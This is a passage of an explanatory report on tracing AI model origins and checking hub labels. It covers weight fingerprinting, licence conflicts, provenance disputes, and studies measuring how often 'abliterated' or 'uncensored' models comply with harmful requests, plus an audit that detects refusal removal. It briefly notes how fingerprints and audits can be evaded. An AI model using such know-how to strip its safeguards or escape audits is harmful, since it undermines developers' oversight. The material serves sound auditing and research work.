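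Ajibode and colleagues report a higher figure in their study of missing metadata, where 87 of 250 distinct licence patterns (34.8%) were incompatible. A pattern is a sequence of licences along a chain of models. The most common conflict was a non-commercial licence followed by a commercial one. The share of models affected could differ from 34.8%, because one pattern may occur thousands of times and another only once.

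They also trained a program to predict missing metadata from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. With the predicted licences, the number of chains they could trace rose from 60,965 to 131,356, while the share of incompatible patterns rose only to 36.8%. These predictions help estimate how common conflicts are, but they don't help a company that wants to use a particular model, because a guess about which licence the publisher would have chosen doesn't give the company permission to use it.

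### Checking parentage from the weights

A model's weights contain evidence of its origin even if its publisher provides none. A fine-tune's weights closely match its parent's at each position, whereas two models trained separately have unrelated weights because training normally starts from random numbers.

Cosine similarity measures this match. For two lists of weights a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

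Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers at matching positions, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The result is 1 if the two lists are identical, and close to 0 if the weights are unrelated and are as often negative as positive.

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA to make this comparison without downloading the whole model. It works as follows:

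1. The tool reads the header of each weight file, which lists the name, shape and location of every tensor.
2. In each large tensor, it selects 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. Their positions depend only on the tensor's role, layer and size, so they are the same in any two models of the same shape.
3. It downloads the parts of the file it needs. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes, compared with roughly 15 gigabytes for the full model.
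4. It compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models.
5. It combines cosine similarity with three other measures to estimate the probability that the model descends from each base.

The other measures compare how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, the small vectors that rescale values inside the network, and the largest singular values of some tensors. Singular values describe how strongly a tensor stretches its input in different directions. The tool reports a parent only if the probability is at least 90%. Between 50% and 90%, it calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

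The method also works on many quantized models. A 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. Other measures separate related and unrelated models less clearly. Unrelated models typically have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 in how they vary from layer to layer, so a value of 0.6 would not be evidence that two models are related. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore show the scores of unrelated pairs next to every result.

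They tested the tool on 15 models whose parents the developers had documented, comparing each with eight candidates. They left two models out of the scoring because the tool could not fully handle them. One had more layers than its parent, and the other used a compressed format that the tool does not unpack. For each of the other 13, the tool ranked the true parent highest. It produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest probability for a true parent was 94.3%, and the highest for an unrelated model was 66.0%.

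The tool was less reliable at identifying how a model had been made. It misclassified a lightly trained fine-tune of Llama 2 as a quantized copy, and it identified the family of a merged model but did not detect the merge.

Finding no false positives in 107 comparisons is encouraging but does not establish a very low error rate. Even if the comparisons were independent, a true false-positive rate of almost 3% would be compatible with this result at 95% confidence. The comparisons are not fully independent, because the same models appear repeatedly.

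Comparing weights cannot reveal some relationships between models, such as distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The new model can learn a great deal from the old one without containing any of its weights. Cosine similarity is also the same whichever model came first, so an investigator needs release dates or other records to tell which model was derived from the other.

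Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also disguise the weights. For example, reordering a network's hidden units moves the weights to different positions, so the samples no longer match. Reordering does not change the singular values, and modelDNA treats a match in singular values without a match in the other measures as suspicious. But researchers have published other attacks that defeat fingerprints previously considered robust, so failing to find a match does not prove that a model is original.

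### Recovering the proportions of a merge

The samples can also show how much of each parent went into a merge. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights at each position, or something close to one, so the sampled weights are combined in the same proportions. The table shows a simplified example with two positions.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.500 | −0.300 |
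| Fine-tune A | 0.520 | −0.300 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.500 | −0.260 |
| Merge | 0.512 | −0.284 |

Fine-tune A raised the first weight by 0.020, and the merge contains 0.012 of that increase, or 60%. Fine-tune B raised the second weight by 0.040, and the merge contains 0.016 of that increase, or 40%. The merge therefore combined A and B in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4.

In a real model, both fine-tunes change nearly every weight, and rounding adds small errors. The tool therefore uses least squares, which finds the proportions β₁, β₂ and so on that minimize the sum of the squared errors in

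y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Here y is the sample from the merge, x₀ the sample from the base, and x₁ and x₂ the samples from the fine-tunes. Subtracting the base is essential because the fine-tunes are so similar (cosine similarities of 0.99 or more) that many combinations of their raw weights would fit almost equally well. Their changes from the base usually point in very different directions, so fitting those changes reveals the proportions of the merge.

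Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on merges with published recipes. The maker of Monarch-7B combined three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose maker varied the proportions by layer, the recovered values for the attention layers correlated at 0.999 with the published ones.

The tool still did not classify Monarch-7B as a merge. Combining the parents removed 21.9% of the error left by the best single parent, and the tool requires at least 30%. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25%, because adding a second model always improves the fit a little by chance. A threshold low enough to catch Monarch-7B would also have labelled some ordinary fine-tunes as merges.

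The user must also supply a list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested a descendant of Monarch-7B but left Monarch-7B off the list, the tool assigned 44% to one of its grandparents, which reflected shared ancestry rather than the model's recipe.

### The Reflection-70B, Llama3-V and Pangu disputes

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA in response to three public disputes, including those over Llama3-V and Reflection-70B. In June 2024, investigators showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Reflection-70B was promoted in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune, but users compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims about it did not hold up. Bin Adil and Aamir treat both cases as settled, but they describe each in a single sentence and cite no account of either investigation.

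The origin of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE remains disputed. Huawei released this 72-billion-parameter model on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, an anonymous group or person called HonestAGI published an analysis on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese news site TMTPost, reports that the evidence included a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code and a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters.

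Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not built it by further training another manufacturer's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also acknowledged using other open-source code under the relevant standards. That would explain the copyright notice, because developers can reuse another model's code without using its weights.

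It does not explain the correlation. HonestAGI had measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer, and the correlation of 0.927 is well above the 0.3 to 0.7 usual for unrelated models. But the measure reduces each layer to a single number per type of weight, so a high correlation is weaker evidence than a match between millions of individual weights. Similar designs or training methods might also produce similar patterns across layers. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder, a technology news site, found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the case as a reason for their tool but report no results for Pangu.

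### Why a false accusation costs more than a missed match

A fourth case, from South Korea, involved a mistaken accusation. On 1 January 2026, the head of Sionic AI claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required participants to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the evidence was a similarity of up to 96.8% between the models' LayerNorm parameters, the small vectors that rescale values inside a network.

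The next day, Upstage held a public briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, and about 2,000 more watched live online. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that Upstage disclosed training logs and checkpoints. On 3 January, the head of Sionic AI apologized for the accusation, which he had made before completing further checks.

The high similarity came from the way it was measured. LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the vectors (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Subtracting their shared average of 1 from every number reduces the similarity to 0, because the two patterns of high and low numbers are unrelated.

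Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* reports the same effect in the real models. The table shows the similarity of their LayerNorm parameters before and after subtracting the average.

| Pair of models | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM (a fine-tune and its parent) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

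A similarity of 0.99 is normal for unrelated models, as Sionic AI would have seen if it had compared Phi and GLM before publishing. The corrected analysis removes the evidence against Upstage, but it does not prove that Solar is independent, because the parameters it covers make up less than 0.0002% of the model. Upstage's training records were better evidence of Solar's independence.

A missed match leaves an incomplete or wrong label unchanged, and someone may still correct it later, but a false accusation spreads immediately, and the accused has to prove that something did not happen. Upstage could do so within a day because it had kept its records and had staff to present them. A hobbyist who trained a model on a rented computer and deleted the intermediate files might never be able to.

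Errors also add up when people check many models. If a tool wrongly matched 1% of unrelated models, a scan of 100,000 of them would produce 1,000 false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir say they set strict thresholds for modelDNA because of this risk. The tool reports that weights are "statistically consistent" with a particular parent but makes no claim about plagiarism. It flags a contradiction only if the publisher has named a parent.

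The right threshold depends on what happens after a match. Someone who has found a security flaw in a base model could privately warn the publishers of all its likely derivatives, including those with only a 60% probability of a match. A mistaken warning would take a publisher a few minutes to deal with, while failing to send a needed one could leave users exposed. Publicly accusing someone of copying a model requires much stronger evidence, preferably from several independent measures, with the scores of unrelated models for comparison.

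## Whether models labelled uncensored really are

A label can also be wrong about what a model does. Many derivatives have "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names to indicate that they will answer requests their parent models refuse. Comparing weights can show that a model was edited, but testers have to check its answers to find out whether the edit worked. They also have to decide what counts as working, because people use "uncensored" for four different properties.

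### Four meanings of "uncensored"

An uncensored model may be one that:

- never uses refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that"
- complies, which means that it tries to do what the user asked
- gives harmful answers, which contain something its developer had reason to withhold
- gives answers that are correct and useful to the person asking

Suppose a publisher of crime novels trains a chatbot never to give away an ending. Somebody edits the model to remove the restriction, then asks who committed the murder in one of the novels. In that book, the gardener is the murderer and the detective dies in the last chapter. The only possible harm is a spoiler. The table shows six responses the edited model might give.

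| Response | Refusal phrase | Complies | Spoils the book | Correct and useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I can't reveal the ending. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The author based the village on a real one. | No | No | No | No |
| I can't resist telling you: it was the gardener. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It was someone the detective had met. | No | Yes, vaguely | No | No |
| It was the vicar, who then kills the detective. | No | Yes | Yes, in part | No |
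| It was it was it was it was | No | No | No | No |

Four of the six responses contain no refusal phrase, so a tester who counted refusal phrases would call the model 67% uncensored. Counting compliant responses instead would give 50%, counting harmful ones 33%, and counting correct and useful ones 17%.

Real models also mix refusal phrases with compliance. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, reports on nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Of these responses, 57% were full refusals, and another 15% began with a refusal or warning but then supplied what the user had asked for. A program that searched for refusal phrases could count both groups as refusals, for a total of up to 72%.

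The article also says that confident nonsense doesn't help an attacker. This is true when the request is for technical instructions, which have to be right to work, but a false rumour can do harm because it is false.

A model can also avoid a request without refusing it, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) tested three community abliterations of Qwen3-8B in a set-up that let the model leave the conversation. All three refused less often than the original. But with some ways of offering the exit, they were much more likely than the original to leave without refusing.

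### Compliance of 20 modified models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "jailbreak" and found 8,608 repositories of text-generating models. The search terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", so some of these publishers may never have claimed to remove refusals. Testing them all would have taken too much computing, so a script chose 20, favouring large and recent models from different families. Eighteen of the 20 have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so their publishers were almost certainly claiming to have removed refusals.

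Sokhansanj gave these models and five unmodified ones the same 50 requests. All but three were plain requests, with no attempt to talk the model out of refusing. GPT-5 classified the responses, and partial compliance counted as compliance. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The label was therefore a good guide to the average model in this sample.

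The "uncensored" label was a poorer guide to any particular model. Compliance rates among the modified models had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, so a model one standard deviation below the average complied with about 69% of requests. The most compliant one answered nearly every request. The unmodified models varied too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%.

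Derivatives of Meta's Llama were among the modified models that complied least. The sample contained abliterated versions of Code Llama 34B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 Nemotron 51B. An "uncensored" version of the DeepSeek model complied more often than its parent but still ranked in the bottom half. The two modified DeepSeek models complied with an average of 50% of the general requests, which Sokhansanj had not based on Chinese or European rules.

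Sokhansanj suggests that Llama's strong safety training may explain the low scores of its derivatives, but notes that the unmodified Qwen models refused even more, and some Qwen derivatives were among the most compliant. Conversion is another possible cause. All three Llama derivatives were GGUF files from redistributors, and a fault in the quantization or the template could have spoiled their answers. One of the most compliant models was a 5-bit GGUF file, so conversion doesn't always lower compliance. Testing the makers' original files alongside the copies would show whether it did here.

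The study would have counted such a fault as a refusal, because it classed nonsense and technical errors as refusals. Nonsense made up 2.6% of the modified models' responses and errors 0.6%, together about one sixth of the responses that did not comply. This barely affects the average but could greatly affect one model's score. With 20 models and 50 requests each, 3.2% is 32 responses. If most of these came from a single model, its low score would reflect damage rather than a remaining tendency to refuse.

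Compliance in this study does not always mean harm. Nearly half of the requests in the paper's appendix concern Chinese rules. One is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another is for a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Most readers outside China would not consider either answer dangerous. Other requests, such as those for phishing messages, are harmful by almost any standard.

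The study did not test whether the answers were correct. Sokhansanj nevertheless concludes that modified models perform comparably on harmless tasks, and that removing refusals therefore does not require giving up capability. The study's own evidence for this is the low rate of nonsense and errors, which shows only that few of the models collapsed. A model can write fluently and still have lost much of its skill at arithmetic, as several merged and compressed models did. Sokhansanj (2026) later published a two-page annotation to the paper, which is worth consulting before reusing its figures.

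### Twelve derivatives of one model

Testing derivatives of a single model avoids differences between model families. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, an undated report by the developer of a toolkit for examining abliterated models, covers 12 derivatives of Google's Gemma 4 12B. Their makers all claim to have removed the model's safety training. Ten are full edits of the weights, and two are adapters.

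The ten full edits complied with between 45.8% and 89.8% of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 21.0% for the original model. Publishers had given similar labels to a model that refused about one request in ten and one that refused more than half. Refusals also varied by subject, and the least compliant edit refused 82% of requests about chemical and biological weapons.

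Two thirds of the requests that the original model complied with (56 of 84) were for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Six of the ten edited models complied with fewer of these requests than the original, even though they were supposed to refuse less. One possible explanation is that some edited models could no longer reproduce the texts accurately. The tester counted a response as a refusal if it named the topic without delivering what the user had asked for, so these failures could have been counted as refusals.

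The clearest evidence that a label may be false comes from the adapters. Their maker also added them to the weights and published the results as complete models, but Abliterlitics found that rounding had erased the edit. The 16-bit format used has only two or three significant digits. Between 0.5 and 1, for example, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5. Abliterlitics did not run HarmBench on these complete models, but without the edit they should refuse about as often as the original.

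### Keyword counts and judge models

Compliance rates also depend on how testers classify the responses. The cheapest method is to search for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as compliance if it is not an error message or a provider block, has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This costs nothing and always gives the same result for the same response, so the researchers could apply it to about 215,000 responses. They acknowledge that some responses contain a listed phrase but comply, and that others refuse in words that are not on the list.

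The rule also misclassifies damaged models. Ten characters of gibberish count as compliance because they contain no refusal phrase, whereas Sokhansanj would have counted them as a refusal. A model that produced only gibberish would therefore count as fully uncensored under this rule and fully censored under Sokhansanj's. Bypassing the chat template, which leaves the weights unchanged, also distorted the count of refusal phrases in *ASCII Attack*.

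A judge model is a language model that reads each response and classifies it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that, in tests of abliterated models, keyword counts matched a judge model's refusal rates on average but differed from them by a mean of 7 points per model. No human checked which was right. Testers can't correct for the difference by adding a fixed amount, because its direction varies. In the Gemma test, the keyword count put compliance 13.3 points lower than the judge model did for one derivative and 8.0 points higher for another.

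Judge models disagree with each other too. Sokhansanj classified 300 responses by hand and compared five judges with these labels.

| Judge model | Same verdict on compliance | Same detailed category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 57.3% |

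All five judges received the same instructions, yet the weakest disagreed with Sokhansanj on almost a third of the simple verdicts. A study that used the weakest judge could report a very different compliance rate for the same responses. GPT-5's agreement with Sokhansanj is very high, but Sokhansanj was the only human labeller and does not mention assigning the labels before seeing the judges' answers. A second, independent labeller would have shown how much of the agreement reflects one person's view of what counts as compliance.

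Testers also have to decide which text the judge should read. In the Gemma test, the judge read the model's hidden reasoning as well as its final answer. For one derivative, the report lists 80 of 400 responses as empty, apparently because the model never finished reasoning, but only 41 as refusals. The judge must therefore have counted at least 39 empty responses as compliance based on the reasoning alone. That makes sense for someone studying misuse, since anyone running the model can read its reasoning, but a user whose application hides the reasoning would have received nothing.

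Compliance rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that two models without their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests, more than the average in Sokhansanj's sample. The difference may come from the models, the requests or how responses were classified. The same article found that changing only the stated reason for a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%, so small differences in wording can matter.

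### An audit that examines the model itself

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) proposes an audit to detect the removal of refusals without judging a model's answers. The audit compares a checkpoint with a trusted reference, normally the official model it came from, and combines two measurements.

One test in the audit measures whether a model still reacts differently to harmful and harmless requests. Hurtado paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar topic and with the same main verb. The audit runs these pairs through the reference model and records the activations in its middle layers at the end of each request. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests gives a direction the model appears to use for refusing. The audit measures how far apart the two groups lie along this direction in the checkpoint being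 tested, and divides that by the distance in the reference model. A result near 1 means the checkpoint reacts as the reference does, and a result near 0 means the reaction has disappeared.

The other measures the shape of the change to the weights. The audit subtracts the checkpoint's weights from the reference's and calculates how much of the difference follows a single pattern. With σ₁ as the largest singular value of the difference, this share is

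σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

If the change to a weight matrix has singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the largest accounts for 9/11, or 82%, of the sum of their squares. With ten equal values, that share is 10%. Simple abliteration removes one direction from many weight matrices, so the share is close to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning usually spreads its changes over many directions, which makes the share lower.

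Each measurement partly makes up for a weakness in the other. The reaction test can miss edits that remove refusals along several directions at once, but these edits still leave a concentrated change in the weights. The weight test reacts to any concentrated change, including one that makes a model refuse more. After Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, it refused every test request but still got the highest possible score on the weight test. The audit combines the two measurements by expressing each as a number of standard deviations from the average and adding them.

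Hurtado tested the audit on 57 uncensored checkpoints and 37 harmless edits, mostly ordinary fine-tunes and merges. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen uncensored checkpoint scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless edit 95% of the time. The reaction test alone reached 0.84, and the weight test alone reached 0.90. At the chosen threshold, the audit caught 53 of the 57 uncensored checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless edits. When Hurtado set the threshold without data from one model family and then tested on that family, the audit caught 90% of uncensored checkpoints and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless edits.

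As with parentage checks, false alarms would add up on a large hub. If 100 of 10,000 uploads were abliterated, the audit would correctly flag about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 1,340 others, at the rates in the main test. Only about one flag in 15 would be right. Hurtado intends a flag to prompt a closer look rather than a rejection.

### Fourteen checkpoints that still refused

Hurtado started from a list of 273 checkpoints but had enough computing time to process only 71, because each model had to be downloaded in full and run on a single workstation. A judge model, Qwen3Guard, classed 57 of the 71 as uncensored. Hurtado excluded the other 14 from the evaluation because they still refused requests.

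The paper does not show that a fifth of the models advertised as uncensored are mislabelled. It calls the 14 "labeled-but-refusing" without explaining whose label it means. This could be the publisher's description, the method that Hurtado's list gives for each model, or the judge's label, which all 71 had. The paper does not describe how publishers advertised the models, and the list of individual checkpoints is available only on request. A publisher who promised only "fewer refusals" could be telling the truth about a model that still refuses.

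The sample was not random either. Hurtado processed as many checkpoints as computing time allowed, and a workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory can't run the largest models at full precision. Some of the 14 may also be misclassified. Each model could write at most 256 tokens, so a reasoning model might have reached the limit before giving its answer. Hurtado removed the hidden reasoning before the judge read the response, and acknowledges that refusals inside it can lead to wrong labels.

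A second judge, IBM's Granite Guardian, checked the responses from 59 checkpoints for harm, and its classification matched the first judge's for 55. In three of the four disagreements, the model was uncensored in the sense that it complied, but Granite Guardian classified none of its responses as harmful.

Leaving out the 14 also limits how useful the accuracy figures are to a hub. The audit had to distinguish successful removals from harmless edits, but it was not tested on failed attempts at removal, which could well trigger a flag. In a separate experiment, Hurtado removed a direction unrelated to the main refusal direction. The weight test gave the highest possible score, even though the reaction test found almost no change and the model still refused. A flag is therefore evidence that somebody edited the model, but not proof that the model is uncensored.

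The audit also depends on a trustworthy reference model. It can still work when someone is honestly mistaken about which official version a model came from. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the base model instead of the official chat model, the weight score fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection. But if the reference has also lost its refusals, the audit finds little difference between the two models. A publisher who knows how the audit works can also evade it. Hurtado recommends that hubs obtain the reference through a signature from its developer instead of accepting whichever parent model the uploader names.

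## How a user can tell that a downloaded model is faulty

Few users can run an audit like Hurtado's, but simpler checks reveal many faults. Most of these checks compare a derivative with its parent. The table lists seven, roughly in order of effort.

| Check | What it requires | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare file lists and hashes | A web browser | Missing files, outdated templates, renamed copies | Damaged weights, faults in the parent |
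| Read the prompt token by token | The original tokenizer and template | Wrong templates, markers split into pieces | Wrong end tokens, damaged weights |
| Change the input and see whether the answer changes | A few short runs | Messages that never reach the model | Answers that are merely poor |
| Run parent and derivative side by side | Access to both models, time to read | Nonsense, runaway text, obvious loss of skill | Rare faults, faults that both models share |
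| Measure perplexity or divergence | A long text, the parent's probabilities | Compression damage | Template faults |
| Run a small benchmark | Up to several hundred questions with known answers | Loss of the tested ability | Untested abilities, changes in disposition |
| Test the advertised trait | Suitable questions, put to both models | False labels | Side effects elsewhere |

### Comparing files and prompts

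A SHA-256 hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes. Hugging Face displays this hash for large files, so a user can compare two sets of weights without downloading either. Small files, such as the template, are easy to open and compare directly.

A user who compares a fine-tune's file hashes with its parent's has to know which files should match. A fine-tune normally keeps its parent's tokenizer but has different weights. If the weights match too, the publisher has uploaded the parent under a new name. Different hashes don't prove that two models differ, because a program can save the same weights in another order or split them across more files.

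Templates can also differ without changing the prompts, as in the Qwen pair that Fafuła studied. Fafuła compared the number of tokens in the two models' prompts, and the counts matched in all 1,080 cases. Two different prompts can have the same length, so comparing the tokens themselves is more reliable when checking only a few conversations.

Hashes are less useful for GGUF files because conversion changes the whole file. They can still reveal an incomplete download or two differently named files with the same contents. A matching hash shows only that a file is an exact copy of another, which may itself be faulty.

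A user can check a prompt by having the application print the token IDs it sends to the model for a short conversation, then comparing them with the IDs that the model developer's own tokenizer and template produce. The IDs have to come from the application because it may ignore the template in the model file. The conversation should include every feature the user needs, such as a system message, a second question or a tool result. This check takes a few minutes and would have exposed the list notation in the Gemma 4 prompts.

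A wrong end token matters only once the model starts to answer, so reading the prompt can't reveal it. To check for one, the user can ask several questions with short answers and see whether the model stops after each answer.

### Inputs that should change the answer

A model can write fluent text even if part of the input never reaches it. To test for this, the user runs two conversations that differ in a single fact. For example, the system message gives the user's name as Ada in one and Omar in the other, and the user then asks "What is my name?" The answers should differ. The test works best with randomness turned off, so that any difference comes from the input.

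The same test works with the fact in other places.

| Where the fact appears | Likely cause if the answer stays the same |
| --- | --- |
| System message | The template leaves out system messages. |
| Earlier message | The application or template drops the history. |
| Tool result | The template has no place for tool results. |
| Start of a long document | The application cuts off old text to save memory. |
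| Picture | The component that processes images is missing or inactive. |

Kim and colleagues used the same idea to confirm that the Falcon-H1 checkpoints which had failed the positive control were ignoring their input. The test is quick, but a badly damaged model may still repeat a name.

### Running the parent alongside

A side-by-side comparison requires the same software, settings and precision for both models. Otherwise, a difference may come from the set-up, as in Fafuła's pilot study with mismatched compression. Even identical set-ups can be unfair if they suit one model better than the other. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) noticed that some of the more than 2,000 models they tested did better with their system prompt and others without it, so they tested every model both ways and kept the better score for each task.

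Many people choose a compressed file because the parent model is too large for their computer. They can compare its answers with those from a hosted copy of the parent, or from a file of similar size from another redistributor. If only one of the two compressed files gives bad answers, that file is probably faulty. If both do, the cause could be the parent, the software, the degree of compression or a template that both redistributors copied.

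### How many prompts to try

Suppose that a fault affects a share p of a model's answers, and that a user tries n prompts chosen at random from those they would normally send. The chance that none of the answers shows the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 5% of answers, a user who tries 20 prompts has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of missing it. The table gives the same calculation for other faults, and the number of prompts needed to bring the chance of missing each one below 5%.

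| Share of answers affected | Chance that 20 prompts miss the fault | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Less than 0.001% | 5 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 35.8% | 59 |
| 1% | 81.8% | 299 |

For small p, the number needed is roughly 3/p. A short chat is therefore enough to notice a collapse but not an occasional fault.

These numbers assume that the user recognizes every faulty answer. Someone who notices only half of them needs 119 prompts instead of 59 to catch a fault that affects 5% of answers. A single bad answer doesn't prove a fault, because working models make mistakes too. The user can ask the parent model the same question several times to see whether it makes the same mistake.

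The prompts also have to be able to trigger the fault. The error in the Transformers code for Zamba2 affected only texts longer than 256 tokens, so a thousand one-line questions would have missed it. Twenty varied prompts, including some that contain long documents, require long answers or call for tools, can be a better test than 59 similar ones.

### Measuring divergence and ability

Spot checks rely on somebody reading the answers. Divergence is a more sensitive measure that compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next token. If p(x) is the parent's probability for token x and q(x) is the derivative's, then

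D = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

Suppose the parent gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a compressed copy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.027. It would be zero if the probabilities matched exactly, and it can never be negative.

Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next in the test text. In this example, the copy looks worse than the parent if the first token comes next, but better if the second one does. Over a long text, these gains and losses can cancel out, so perplexity may barely change even though the model's predictions have changed. Divergence avoids this problem, but it requires the parent's probabilities for the whole text.

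Both measures work best for conversions, which should behave exactly like the original. High divergence in a fine-tune may mean that the training worked, since fine-tuning is meant to change the model. Testers usually run both measures on plain text without the chat template, so a template fault doesn't affect the result.

A benchmark measures ability directly, but small benchmarks detect only large losses. If the parent answers a share p₁ of questions correctly and the derivative a share p₂, the number of questions needed for each model is approximately

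n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

A user needs about 12 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in score from 78% to 28% at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance, detecting a fall to 68% takes about 300 questions, and a fall to 76% takes about 7,000, more than five times as many as GSM8K's test set contains.

Asking both models the same questions helps, because neither can get an easier set by chance. Kahana and colleagues tested this in an automated search for the best derivative of each of four base models. When the search used an average of 50 questions per model, it chose better models on average if all candidates got the same questions. Among 617 Llama models, this improved the chosen model's average rank from 6.5 to 3.0. With only 10 questions per model, shared questions made no consistent difference.

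The search tested each model on 30 questions, kept the best 100 and tested those further. The model it selected had an average rank between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the family. A few dozen questions can therefore eliminate the weakest models, but choosing among the better ones takes hundreds.

### Testing the advertised trait

A model can pass all these checks and still lack the trait its publisher advertises. For example, a coding adapter that has no effect on its parent model will do as well as the parent on every test.

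Comparing weights can't show whether an edit worked, so users need to test both the original and the modified model for the trait the edit was meant to change. To check that models were correctly labeled as official or abliterated, Fafuła gave them six sensitive prompts in Polish and English. The official models refused all or nearly all of the prompts, and the abliterated ones refused at most one in six. Fafuła doesn't treat these results as estimates of how often each model refuses.

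Six prompts are enough to tell apart models that behave very differently, but not to show that a model has lost all its refusals. A model that still refuses 30% of requests like these has about a 42% chance of refusing at most one of the six. If the advertised trait is a modest improvement, such as slightly better code, the test needs as many questions as a benchmark.

### Downloads and likes

Most people skip at least some of these checks and look for signs that others trust a model. Download counts are the most visible sign, but they don't show how many people have used a model successfully. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, by default a configuration file, including requests that ask only for information about the file. It counts each GGUF file separately, so one person who copies a repository with 20 of them can add 20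 downloads. Hugging Face also states that its download figures are "not deduplicated by user".

A model's lifetime download total can fall. A participant in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* concludes that this seems to have happened to several models, for unknown reasons. These drops may help explain why download figures from different dates disagree.

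Publishers can also inflate download and like counts. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a report by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a malicious repository that reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list and gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer concludes that the numbers were almost certainly fake.

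Genuine download and like counts are only weakly related to a model's quality. Kadasi and colleagues compared popularity rank with performance across 500 sentiment models. On easy examples, the correlation was 0.20 to 0.27 for downloads and 0.14 to 0.19 for likes, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. On difficult tweets, neither correlation was statistically significant.

Part of the weakness comes from the test, which used English tweets. One model cited as popular but poor ranked 12th for downloads and 266th for performance on those tweets, but it has "german" in its name. People may have downloaded it for German text, which it might handle well.

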